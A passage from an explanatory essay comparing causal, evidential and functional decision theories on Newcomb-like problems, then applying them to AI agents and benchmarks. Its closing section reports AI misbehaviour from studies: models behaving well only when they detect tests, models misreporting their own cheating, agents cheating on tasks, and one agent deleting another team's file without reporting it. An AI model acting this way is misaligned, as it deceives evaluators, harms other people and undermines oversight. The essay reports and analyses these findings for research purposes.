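Chloe ends up judging each choice by how much wealth it *creates* compared with the alternative, given the boxes that players who make that choice usually find. Two-boxing creates $1,000 and one-boxing destroys $1,000, although one-boxers still end up far richer. Erica then asks about a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. Players who take X average $10 but would have got $20 from Y, so they waste $10. Players who take Y get $20 but would have averaged $90 from X, so they waste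 $70. By Chloe's standard, X is therefore the better choice, even though it leaves players with half as much money on average. Chloe accepts this result, but few people who aren't already causal theorists are likely to agree.

### A game with equal opportunities

Lewis looked for a case in which causal theorists could use the taunt against their opponents, and concluded that there was none. Wells thinks there is one. In Wells's example, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent must either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying seems pointless, since the box is the same either way.

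A predictor then forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box, and sets a light:

| Box contains | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | On | On or off, by a coin toss |
| Invoice | On or off, by a coin toss | Off |

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to see it.

Suppose the forecast is always right and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If it pays for the box, the box must contain the cheque, so it gains $3,000. If it takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only two-thirds, so that option is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000. So an EDT agent that looks will pay $3,000 for a box it could take for free, whatever it sees. It can foresee this, so it pays $2,000 to avoid looking, then takes the box for free, and loses $1,000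 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The coin toss was equally favourable to both agents, so Wells blames the difference on EDT's advice.

One objection is that the EDT agent does worse than the CDT agent only because it can't bind itself to look at the light and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the CDT agent can't bind itself either, so this inability doesn't explain the difference.

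Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that the case shows what Wells claims. Ahmed argues that it could represent four decision problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. Ahmed also offers a case in which CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents but end up poorer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, explains that part of the complaint is that the agents start with different evidence, because each knows which theory it will use after seeing the light. Weatherson replies that agents in Newcomb's problem also start with different evidence. This difference is also what made Skalse's requirement of shared beliefs awkward.

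Weatherson then gives an example without this difference. Chooser sees how a fair coin lands and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon hasn't seen the coin but has accurately predicted Chooser's strategy, and uses the announcement to guess how the coin landed. It guesses at random if the announcement tells it nothing or surprises it. Chooser's payoffs are:

| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
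|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Every agent says "Up" on heads. On tails, an EDT agent expects an average of 34 from "Up". It expects 44 from "Down", because the demon will have foreseen that answer and will guess tails. It therefore says "Down", so its announcements always reveal how the coin landed, and it averages 42 over the whole game.

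Causal theories give different answers here, and some give the same answer as EDT. Gallow's theory compares how much each announcement adds over the other when the demon expects it. If the demon expects "Up", then "Up" is worth 34 and "Down" would have been worth 22, so "Up" adds 12. If the demon expects "Down", then "Down" is worth 44 and "Up" would have been worth 40, so "Down" adds only 4. An agent using this theory therefore always says "Up". The demon then learns nothing, and the agent averages 127.

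Weatherson doesn't think this refutes EDT. If we replace the 400 with any positive number below 60, EDT agents do better than Gallow's. Yet that number doesn't affect what to say after tails, the only point where the two theories disagree. Weatherson concludes that we can't use earnings to choose between theories that judge each choice by its prospects from that point on. An agent that chooses its whole policy before the coin lands, as a UDT agent does, would get the better result in both versions of the game. Weatherson leaves open whether defenders of such theories can appeal to earnings.

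### Testing theories as if they were medicines

Greene makes perhaps the best case for judging decision theories by their results. If two agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd for the more rational one to do systematically worse *because* it is more rational. Greene calls a theory designed to avoid this a "success-first" decision theory, and proposes testing theories in thought experiments the way a pharmacologist tests medicines.

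We can run two different experiments on Newcomb's problem. In the first, we vary the *act* and hold the contents of box B constant, and two-boxing always produces $1,000 more. In the second, we vary the agent's *decision theory* and apply the same accurate prediction method to every agent. Agents whose theory recommends one-boxing then get about $1,000,000, and agents whose theory recommends two-boxing get about $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene argues that even someone who cares only about causes can favour one-boxing.

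Greene counts only experiments in which the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited computing power, and in which their rewards don't depend essentially on which theory they use. Similarly, poisoning every patient who receives a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is ineffective. Newcomb's problem passes this test, as it passed Yudkowsky's, so Greene rejects the common complaint that the predictor "rewards irrationality".

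A success-first theory sometimes disagrees with EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, it recommends smoking, because neither smoking nor having a theory that permits smoking causes the lesion. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, it recommends leaving the visible $1,000 behind, while CDT and EDT both recommend taking it.

Greene finds no existing theory fully satisfactory. Edward McClennen's "resolute choosers" stick to plans they have actually made, so they two-box if nobody warns them about the problem before the prediction. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory tells agents to follow the plan they would have chosen before they had any evidence. But if these agents judge plans by what the plans cause, the best plan depends on whether the prediction has already happened, and an agent without evidence can't easily estimate how likely that is. Greene thinks FDT might avoid this difficulty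 because it doesn't rely on time or causation.

Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every acceptable experiment, so a theory's success is always relative to the problems tested. A causal theorist can accept all of Greene's results and still say that the rational act is the one that wins when we vary acts. The experiments clarify what the two sides disagree about, but they don't settle which variable we should vary.

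### A seller who profits from CDT

In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent never loses money it already had. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which the agent does lose money, even though it could walk away. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and the buyer knows all this.

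At least one box contains $3, whatever the seller predicted. The buyer's probabilities that box 1 and box 2 are full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Because buying a box can't change its contents, CDT values that box at

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more, and the buyer buys a box. But the seller has probably foreseen which one, so the box is full only a quarter of the time. The buyer's average result is

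0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

An EDT agent uses the second figure from the start and keeps its money, while a CDT agent accepts that figure only once it has paid.

A causal theorist might object that the two sides disagree about how to calculate expected value, so an expected loss proves little. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes. It knows it will buy one on Tuesday and treats that purchase like any other event it can predict, so it expects to lose $0.25. It therefore pays the $0.20, although it could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

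Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this more serious than being outperformed. Any theory does worse than some rival in a problem designed to reward the rival, as Skalse's construction shows, but such problems needn't make an agent give up money it could have kept. The difference is also practical. Someone who thinks one-boxing is rational might still use CDT because nobody is likely to offer them Newcomb's boxes. But if other people can make money from CDT agents, they have a reason to set up situations where they can do so.

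### Can causal theorists avoid the loss?

Defenders of CDT could deny that anyone can predict a CDT agent well enough, but the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55 percent of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. A CDT agent still values at least one box at $1.05 or more, while the box it buys is worth 94.5 cents on average. A program that always responds the same way is perfectly predictable to anyone who has its source code. People are somewhat predictable too. By October 2020, one online program for playing rock-paper-scissors had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61 percent more often than it lost.

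Tossing a coin helps if the seller can't predict how it will land. But ordinary CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the better-looking box. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin, and then a CDT agent will choose without one.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the version of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer use, in which the agent relies on the beliefs it had before deliberating. Schwarz thinks a choice must still look best at the moment the agent makes it. An agent about to buy box 1 should expect the money to be in box 2, so it can't rationally buy box 1, and the same applies to box 2. It also can't rationally refuse both, since both would then probably contain money. Schwarz's agent therefore stays undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average, does better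 than an EDT agent and has no reason to pay on Monday.

If the seller can foresee the agent's choice, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but can also understand the view that rationality does not determine what to do here. In that case, paying $0.20 on Monday would be a sensible way for an agent to guard against a mistake it expects to make on Tuesday. This is a good defence against the charge that CDT *recommends* a certain loss, but it is less useful to someone who needs a program that will act on Tuesday.

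Other repairs change CDT more. An agent could follow on Tuesday the plan it would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the certain loss because refusing both offers is better than paying to cancel, but the agent still buys a box when there is only one sale. The agent could instead use several probability distributions (a credal set), including one under which box 1 is probably empty and another under which box 2 is, and judge each purchase by its worst case. This agent buys nothing and still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this a substantial change to CDT because the agent no longer assigns a single probability to every event.

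In 2015, Conitzer published a similar scheme that guarantees a loss for EDT agents, based on a puzzle about an agent that wakes without remembering whether it has woken before. So a theory's defenders can't treat a guaranteed loss as decisive only when their rivals suffer it.

### Why winning isn't enough

In *Winning isn't enough*, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton question whether we can choose a decision theory by its performance at all. They consider four things people might mean by saying that a theory "wins", and argue that each gives little guidance without further principles about what to believe and how to choose.

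A theory might count as winning if it never leads to a sure loss or a dominated plan. Meeting this standard shows only that the theory's users act *as if* they had some prior, and many incompatible priors would meet it. An agent can even start with deliberately imprecise probabilities, pick any plan they permit, and still avoid sure losses.

A decision procedure might count as winning if its performance approaches the best possible over time. DiGiovanni and Clifton reply that this assumes unlimited attempts and clear feedback. People trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have neither, because they observe only indirect signs of success and can't try again after a permanent disaster.

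A good record is more useful, but only if whatever produced it still applies. We might trust gut feelings about people but not about share prices because we have some idea why intuition works better for people. If we also justify that idea by its record, we need a reason to expect that record to continue, and so on. DiGiovanni and Clifton think the regress has to end in principles such as Occam's razor, which we accept for reasons other than their past success.

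Finally, a theory might count as winning because it recommends what already seems right, such as refusing to pay a blackmailer. The objection is that this judges the theory by our intuitions about acts rather than by the acts' consequences.

A commenter replied that these principles are practical too, because we would drop any principle that kept leading to false conclusions. But the hypothesis that Occam's razor will stop working tomorrow fits everything we have seen. To dismiss it, we have to prefer the simpler hypothesis, which already relies on Occam's razor.

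The argument succeeds against the view that payoffs alone can identify the correct theory. But payoffs can still rank the available procedures once a developer has decided which problems matter and how likely they are. DiGiovanni and Clifton favour suspending judgement when no principle settles those questions, and accept that this may leave us with no idea what to do about the distant future.

### Which act is rational, and which agent to build

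Even a causal theorist can think that one act is rational now but that we should build a procedure that would choose another. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that, before the predictor examines the agent, CDT recommends committing to one-boxing, and paying to do so if necessary. A commitment made then helps cause the million to be in the box. Schwarz agrees that anyone who could choose in advance whether to be a one-boxer should choose to be one.

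A causal theorist who designs an AI before anyone has made predictions about it should therefore build a one-boxer. The designer can compare procedures by their average payoff, worst case or regret, and can reject a procedure that would buy one of the seller's boxes, without accepting that one-boxing is rational once the AI faces the boxes. On this view, the AI wastes $1,000 each time it one-boxes, but building it was still the right decision because an AI that took both boxes would nearly always find box B empty.

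The agreement ends when the design can no longer affect the prediction. Suppose a predictor filled box B last year, after forecasting what kind of AI a company would release this year. A causal theorist at the company can't change that forecast, so they should build a two-boxer. An evidential theorist whose choice of design is good evidence about the forecast should build a one-boxer. Greene excludes cases in which the prediction comes before the agent exists, because they test whatever produces the agent rather than the agent's own theory. But here the company produces the agent, so its designers face Newcomb's problem themselves and need a decision theory of their own to choose the agent's.

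## The same two procedures scored by each standard

A designer who compares agents by their payoffs still has to choose a standard, and that choice can reverse the ranking. One example is the comparison of TDT and CDT on three problems: Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor; drnickbone's Problem 1, in which Omega simulates a TDT agent; and Discrimination, in which Omega leaves box B empty for TDT agents.

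| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Problem 1 | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |

The payoffs follow Nozick's and drnickbone's descriptions of the problems. The scores below are new calculations from those payoffs, not results from the literature.

### Two problems, then three

This first comparison leaves out Discrimination. TDT earns $999,000 more on Newcomb's problem and CDT earns $1,000 more on Problem 1, so neither dominates the other. TDT's worst payoff is higher ($1,000,000 against CDT's $1,000), and its largest regret is smaller ($1,000 against $999,000).

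Adding Discrimination changes the result under both worst-case standards. Each theory now has a worst payoff of $1,000, so they tie under maximin. TDT's largest regret rises to $1,000,000 while CDT's stays at $999,000, so minimax regret selects CDT, by only $1,000. If Omega's prize in Discrimination were $998,000 instead of $1,000,000, minimax regret would select TDT again.

A defender of TDT can reply that Discrimination fails Yudkowsky's fairness test and shouldn't count. Even then, TDT wouldn't dominate CDT, because Problem 1 would still count.

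When the class includes all three problems, Problem 1 has no effect on minimax regret, because its $1,000 is never the largest regret. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes the same weakness in decisions about energy networks and other long-lived infrastructure. Planners like minimax regret because it doesn't require probabilities for distant futures. But a few scenarios often determine the result, and the choice of those scenarios may be as arbitrary as the probabilities it replaces.

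### How common is each problem?

Let q, p and d be the frequencies of Newcomb's problem, Problem 1 and Discrimination. TDT's average lead over CDT is

999,000q − 1,000p − 1,000,000d,

so TDT has the higher average exactly when

999q > p + 1000d.

If Discrimination never happens, TDT is ahead unless Problem 1 is at least 999 times as common as Newcomb's problem, so a designer could be very unsure about the frequencies and still be confident that TDT is ahead. If Problem 1 never happens, TDT is ahead only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more common than Discrimination. If all three are equally common, CDT averages about $667,667 and TDT $667,000.

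The inequality also assumes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds perfectly to the agent's theory. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander's own measure is the average payoff if a policy-maker got everybody to adopt the theory. Suppose that adopting CDT instead of a theory that one-boxes raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by Δ. The one-boxing theory's lead is then

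$1,000,000 × Δ − $1,000.

This is $999,000 when Δ is 1, as in the table, but CDT is ahead if Δ is below 0.001. (Sjölander compares CDT with EDT. A TDT agent that knew its choice had so little influence on the forecast would two-box too, and the theories would tie.)

Sjölander's measure can also disagree with a comparison between agents in the same population. In *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, a follow-up to the original post, drnickbone considers a version of Problem 1 in which Omega simulates an agent drawn at random from a population where a share s runs TDT and the rest run CDT. If s is above 1/1000, TDT agents do best by one-boxing, so box B is full with probability s. TDT agents then average $1,000,000 × s, and CDT agents average $1,000 more. Yet each agent would get $1,000,000 if the whole population ran TDT, and only $1,000 if it all ran CDT.

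### Regret compared with what?

So far, regret has meant the shortfall from the higher of the two theories' payoffs. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* distinguished winning as much as possible from winning the most of all possible agents. In Discrimination, TDT agents win as much as they can, since no choice could get them more than $1,000, but some other agents win more.

This suggests a different benchmark, which is the most that a theory's followers could have earned if it had given them different advice. Causal decision theorists would prefer a third benchmark, the most an agent could have taken from the boxes as they actually were. The regrets for Newcomb's problem, Problem 1 and Discrimination, in that order, are:

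| Benchmark | TDT's regrets | CDT's regrets | Minimax regret selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better theory's payoff | $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 | $999,000, $0, $0 | CDT |
| The best advice for the theory's own followers | $0, $0, $0 | $999,000, $0, $0 | TDT |
| The best act given the boxes' contents | $1,000, $1,000, $0 | $0, $0, $0 | CDT |

The second benchmark removes the effect of Omega's prejudice in Discrimination. It also doesn't count Problem 1 against TDT, because TDT's followers would have received $1,000 if it had advised them to two-box. The third turns Lewis's reply to "Why ain'cha rich?" into a score. Each benchmark therefore presupposes part of an answer to the dispute it is meant to help settle.

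### Choosing the theory by a coin toss

A designer can also leave the choice of theory to chance. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, shows that when each of two options is better in some state, minimax regret always recommends randomising between them, and gives a formula for the probability. Let λ be the probability of choosing TDT. The expected regret is $999,000 × (1−λ) in Newcomb's problem and $1,000,000 × λ in Discrimination. The two are equal when

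λ = 999/1999 ≈ 0.49975,

and the largest expected regret is then about $499,750, roughly half of what it is for either theory alone.

Maximin again recommends a biased coin, this one choosing TDT with a probability of about 0.50025. The designer can then expect at least about $500,750 in every problem, although each theory alone guarantees only $1,000. Averaging never requires a coin, because a mixture's average always lies between the two theories' averages.

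Randomising sometimes brings little benefit. Without Discrimination, the minimax-regret designer should choose TDT with probability 0.999, which reduces the largest expected regret from $1,000 to $999.

These figures assume that the designer tosses the coin first and that each problem's setup then depends on the theory drawn. If the agent instead tosses the coin when it chooses, the result depends on the predictor. If the predictor simulates the agent once, with a separate toss, the average payoff in Newcomb's problem is the same. If the predictor fills box B only when the agent is more likely to one-box than not, the box will be empty at λ = 0.49975, and the agent will average about $500.

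Nozick's original predictor also leaves box B empty for anyone who randomises. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) suggests how odd this rule is with the example of a hypothetical predictor that leaves the box empty for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms.

The designer may also wish they had not agreed to the toss. Once the coin has selected TDT, the largest regret is $1,000,000 again, and a designer who still wants to minimise it would rather switch to CDT or toss again. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) studies this kind of reversal in statistics, where a researcher commits to a rule and wants to abandon it after seeing the data. It shows that the rule's recommendation remains optimal for someone who holds the least favourable prior and updates it on the data.

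In this example, that prior gives Newcomb's problem a probability of about 0.50025 and Discrimination about 0.49975, which makes the two theories equally good on average. A designer who thinks Newcomb's problem is much more common than Discrimination has no good reason to keep CDT just because the coin selected it.

### A third procedure

*Sneaky Strategies for TDT* describes an agent whose procedure, S, is to two-box if it can prove that it isn't the simulated agent and to one-box otherwise. The agent gets $1,000,000 in Newcomb's problem. In Problem 1, if Omega reveals the simulated program's code, the agent can see that the code differs from its own, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

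On these two problems, S dominates both TDT and CDT. It has no regret on either problem, and its average payoff is the highest if both problems have some weight. Adding S makes TDT inadmissible, although TDT's payoffs haven't changed.

With Discrimination included, the result depends on whether Omega's test counts S as a form of TDT:

- If it doesn't, S gets $1,001,000 there and still dominates both theories.
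- If it does, S gets only $1,000. It dominates TDT but not CDT, and without a coin toss minimax regret still selects CDT.

Either way, S doesn't change how TDT and CDT compare with each other under maximin, minimax regret or averaging. S never earns more than the better of them on any problem, so adding it doesn't change their regrets. One of Lim and Park's axioms for minimax regret is that adding options that are never strictly the best can't change which of the old options the rule selects, unless it now selects a new one.

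Like Bob, the TDT program that relied on a comment in its code, S gets $1,000 less than CDT if Omega simulates S itself. Omega could also pick the program to simulate at random from all versions of TDT, without revealing its choice. No version could then prove that it wasn't the simulated one.

drnickbone also considers a TDT agent that refuses to let any other theory beat it. This "spoiler" two-boxes in Problem 1, so the simulated agent does too, and box B is empty for everybody. On Newcomb's problem and Problem 1, the spoiler gets $1,000,000 and $1,000, while CDT gets $1,000 on both. The spoiler therefore dominates CDT, but only by giving up $999,000 in Problem 1 and costing the CDT agent $1,000,000. One argument for doing this is that a theory that never loses to a rival might take over the population of agents. drnickbone thought it sounded like a rather unfriendly AI.

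A statistician can't make an estimator dominant in this way, because one estimator's risk doesn't depend on what another estimator would do. That isn't true of the procedures in Problem 1, so dominance there is a weaker reason to prefer a procedure.

### A rival that changes the order of the other two

S left the order of TDT and CDT alone, but a much worse procedure can reverse it under minimax regret. Suppose the host of Newcomb's problem pays a special bonus to followers of a procedure Z, so they leave with $1,100,000. They get nothing in Problem 1 or Discrimination. With all three problems in the class and no coin tosses, the largest regrets are:

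| Available procedures | TDT | CDT | Z | Minimax regret selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDT and CDT | $1,000,000 | $999,000 | | CDT |
| TDT and Z | $100,000 | | $1,000,000 | TDT |
| CDT and Z | | $1,099,000 | $1,001,000 | Z |
| All three | $1,000,000 | $1,099,000 | $1,001,000 | TDT |

Compared in pairs, CDT beats TDT, TDT beats Z, and Z beats CDT. When all three are available, minimax regret selects TDT, but without Z it would select CDT.

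Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option beats all the others in some scenario, adding a suitably designed alternative can always make it the minimax-regret choice. They warn that this lets people game a planning process with artificial options. Someone who wanted a particular AI agent to win a minimax-regret comparison could likewise add a competitor designed for that purpose.

Maximin avoids this problem because a procedure's worst payoff doesn't depend on the other procedures. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that maxmin expected utility, the version for credal sets, avoids it too.

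Averaging regret avoids the problem too, and Anderson and Zachary prove that it is essentially the only way of combining regrets that does. If Z has the highest payoff in a decision problem, increasing that payoff raises TDT's and CDT's regrets there by the same amount. A rule whose comparison of TDT with CDT doesn't depend on Z must therefore rank them the same way after any equal increase in both regrets. Among continuous rules that never rank a procedure higher for having more regret, only those that minimise a weighted sum of the regrets meet this condition. The weights act as probabilities, and minimising average regret is the same as maximising average payoff.

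### Standard, class or rivals?

Two designers can disagree about whether to build TDT or CDT even if they differ only in the standard they use. Suppose both expect to meet Newcomb's problem 90 percent of the time and Discrimination 10 percent of the time, and can build only one of these two procedures. The designer who compares average payoffs prefers TDT, which is ahead by $799,100. The designer who minimises the largest regret, without randomising between the procedures, prefers CDT.

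Two people who both want to minimise the largest regret can still disagree about whether to build TDT or CDT. If only one of them counts Discrimination, they disagree about the problem class. If both count it but only one includes Z among the rival procedures, they disagree about which rivals to compare. S instead gives them both a reason to build neither TDT nor CDT.

This comparison of TDT and CDT depends most on which problems are in the class. If Discrimination is left out, maximin and minimax regret both favour TDT, and so does averaging unless Problem 1 is at least 999 times as common as Newcomb's problem.

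## Which problems AI agents meet, and how tests weight them

Whether a one-boxing agent earns more than a two-boxing one depends on how often agents deal with somebody who can predict them. There is good evidence that AI agents already meet situations with part of the structure of Newcomb's problem, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens.

### Copies, public weights and simulated deployments

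Many of these situations involve copies. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, write that interacting agents often run on the same family of language models, or even on the same system, partly because users choose from a few highly capable models. This is a description of common practice, not a measured rate. For a rough idea of scale, suppose three models have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market and agents meet at random. Two agents would then run the same model 38 percent of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04).

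Two agents that run on the same model may still choose differently. Kundu and colleagues note that agents rarely meet an exact copy of themselves, which would need the same model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same instructions. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different instructions even if one company supplies both.

How often an agent must meet copies of itself for cooperation to score higher depends on the stakes. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two betrayers get 1 each, and a lone betrayer gets 5 while the victim gets 0. An agent that always cooperates gets 2 more against its own copy than an agent that always betrays gets against its own. The cooperator gets 1 less than the betrayer against a stranger who betrays, and 2 less against a stranger who cooperates. So cooperating has the higher average only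 if copies make up more than a third of the agent's opponents when strangers betray, or more than half when strangers cooperate. A weight of 1/980 on Newcomb's problem was enough to favour EDT over CDT, but only because box B can hold a thousand times as much as box A.

An opponent could also predict an agent by running its model. Anyone can download the weights of an open model or buy access to most closed ones. The seller who makes money from CDT agents needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If an agent buys box 1 in 60 percent of cases, a seller who runs the same model 101 times will identify its more common choice about 98 percent of the time. She would also need to know the agent's private instructions and what it remembers from earlier conversations. People will plausibly do this to agents that handle money, but we can only guess how often.

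The clearest case of an actual predictor is a developer who tests a model before releasing it. In simulations from the summer of 2026, Anthropic's researchers looked for serious misbehaviour in models from six developers, including Anthropic (Anthropic, 2026). When a developer uses such results to decide what a model may do after release, the simulated agent's choices affect the deployed agent's situation, as in drnickbone's Problem 1.

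The resemblance is weaker if the agent can tell that it is in a test. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the lower rate could mean either that the model is less aware of being tested or that its awareness is harder to see. An agent that recognises tests can behave well in them and differently afterwards, which makes the developer a poor predictor of its behaviour. Procedure S does something similar when it two-boxes once it can prove that it isn't the simulated agent.

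User reports of AI misbehaviour don't show how often agents meet copies or predictors. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports. Overeager behaviour appears in 43 percent of them and destructive actions in 17 percent, but the published breakdown has no category for copies or predictors. It also counts complaints rather than encounters, and users would rarely notice that somebody had simulated their agent before bargaining with it.

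### What language models do in Newcomb-like problems

Caspar Oesterheld and others introduced DTBench, a set of questions about such problems, in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it now has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model can reason about the problems. The other 130 probe attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing. Random guessing gets 40 percent of the objective questions right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98 percent.

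Models that understand these problems mostly favour one-boxing. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which greater capability was associated with attitudes more favourable to EDT. Oesterheld and others had found the same trend earlier. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, tested 15 models on 64 Newcomb-like problems. Support for EDT averaged 84 percent across 5,760 responses.

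In the 2026 post *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, all seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, one-boxed in Newcomb's problem. As the title indicates, they also chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Of CDT, simple EDT and FDT, only FDT recommends both choices.

That is weak evidence that the models follow anything like FDT. Both puzzles are famous, so a model could repeat answers from its training data without reasoning through them. In an earlier test, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, jacktlab warned that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons, and asked whether different wording would change the answers. In another setting, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models gave unreliable accounts of their own conduct. When researchers asked about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently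 acknowledge them, and described them as wrong less than half the time.

Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a prisoner's dilemma, which is better evidence than asking for their views. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, with ten runs at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o betrayed essentially every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always betrayed at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. They began cooperating every time somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini betrayed at every level, as CDT recommends.

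Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of runs when the stated similarity was 80 percent, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher levels of similarity. None of CDT, EDT and FDT recommends cooperating with a fairly similar player and betraying an identical one.

Even the six models with a regular pattern are hard to classify, because an agent's choice depends on how it interprets the similarity score. A score of X could mean that the other player makes the same choice with probability X and the opposite choice otherwise. With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is then worth 3X and betraying is worth 5 − 4X, so an EDT agent cooperates if X is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. The score could also mean that the other player makes the same choice with probability X and otherwise betrays. Cooperating is still worth 3X, but betraying is then worth only 1, so an EDT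 agent cooperates if X is above 1/3, or about 33 percent.

Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning, though few models assumed that a dissimilar player would do the opposite. So with these payoffs, a model that betrays at 50 percent similarity could be following CDT, or it could be following EDT and assuming that a dissimilar player will do the opposite.

Some models also responded to mentions of similarity that carried no information. The Gemini, Grok and Qwen models cooperated even when the prompt said the similarity score was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. A more revealing experiment would use another instance of the same model as the predictor, make the agent's score depend on the predictor's predictions, and avoid the wording of famous puzzles.

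### The test cases are the prior

If a benchmark scores a model by its average loss over n test cases, the score is the model's Bayes risk under a prior that gives each case a probability of 1/n. Adding ten slight variations on one case makes that kind of problem count for more, whether or not agents meet it more often in real life. A benchmark that reports each model's worst case applies a minimax standard instead.

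Cooper and colleagues publish the weights in their Conceptual Reasoning Index: 60 percent for judging arguments, 20 percent for logical consistency and 20 percent for the objective questions in DTBench. A one-point gain in judging arguments therefore raises the index three times as much as a one-point gain on DTBench. They plan to retire tests on which models score close to the maximum. This will make it easier to distinguish between models, but it will also change the prior, even if agents still meet the same problems.

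Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. This benchmark reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for 20 models, as an average that weights 25 scenarios equally. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the testers ran each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Since 25 scenarios can't be divided equally among 11 environments, the average gives some environments more weight than others.

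OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest average, at 0.8 percent. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives the averages for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because no cheating rate can exceed 100 percent, each average limits what a model's rate could be in its worst scenario. That rate is at least the average and at most 25 times the average:

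| Model | Average cheating rate | Lowest possible rate in worst scenario | Highest possible rate in worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 8.0% | 100% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 50.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 62.8% | 100% |

Astra therefore stays ahead of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash if we rank the models by their worst scenario. Fable's place depends on how the cheating is spread across scenarios. Fable moves ahead of Astra if it cheats equally often in every scenario and Astra's few cheats are concentrated in one. But if nearly all of Fable's cheating happens in one scenario, it could fall behind Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose average is about 15 times as high.

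Minimax regret would compare each model with the best model in the same scenario. If some model never cheats in a given scenario, every other model's regret there is its cheating rate. The two worst-case rankings can therefore differ only if there are scenarios in which all 20 models sometimes cheat.

A reliable worst-case score needs more data than a reliable average. Suppose a model has a 4 percent chance of cheating in every run, and testers run each of 25 scenarios five times. There is a 99 percent chance that it cheats at least once in the 125 runs. One cheat in a scenario's five runs is a rate of 20 percent, so the worst scenario's observed rate will almost certainly be at least five times the true rate.

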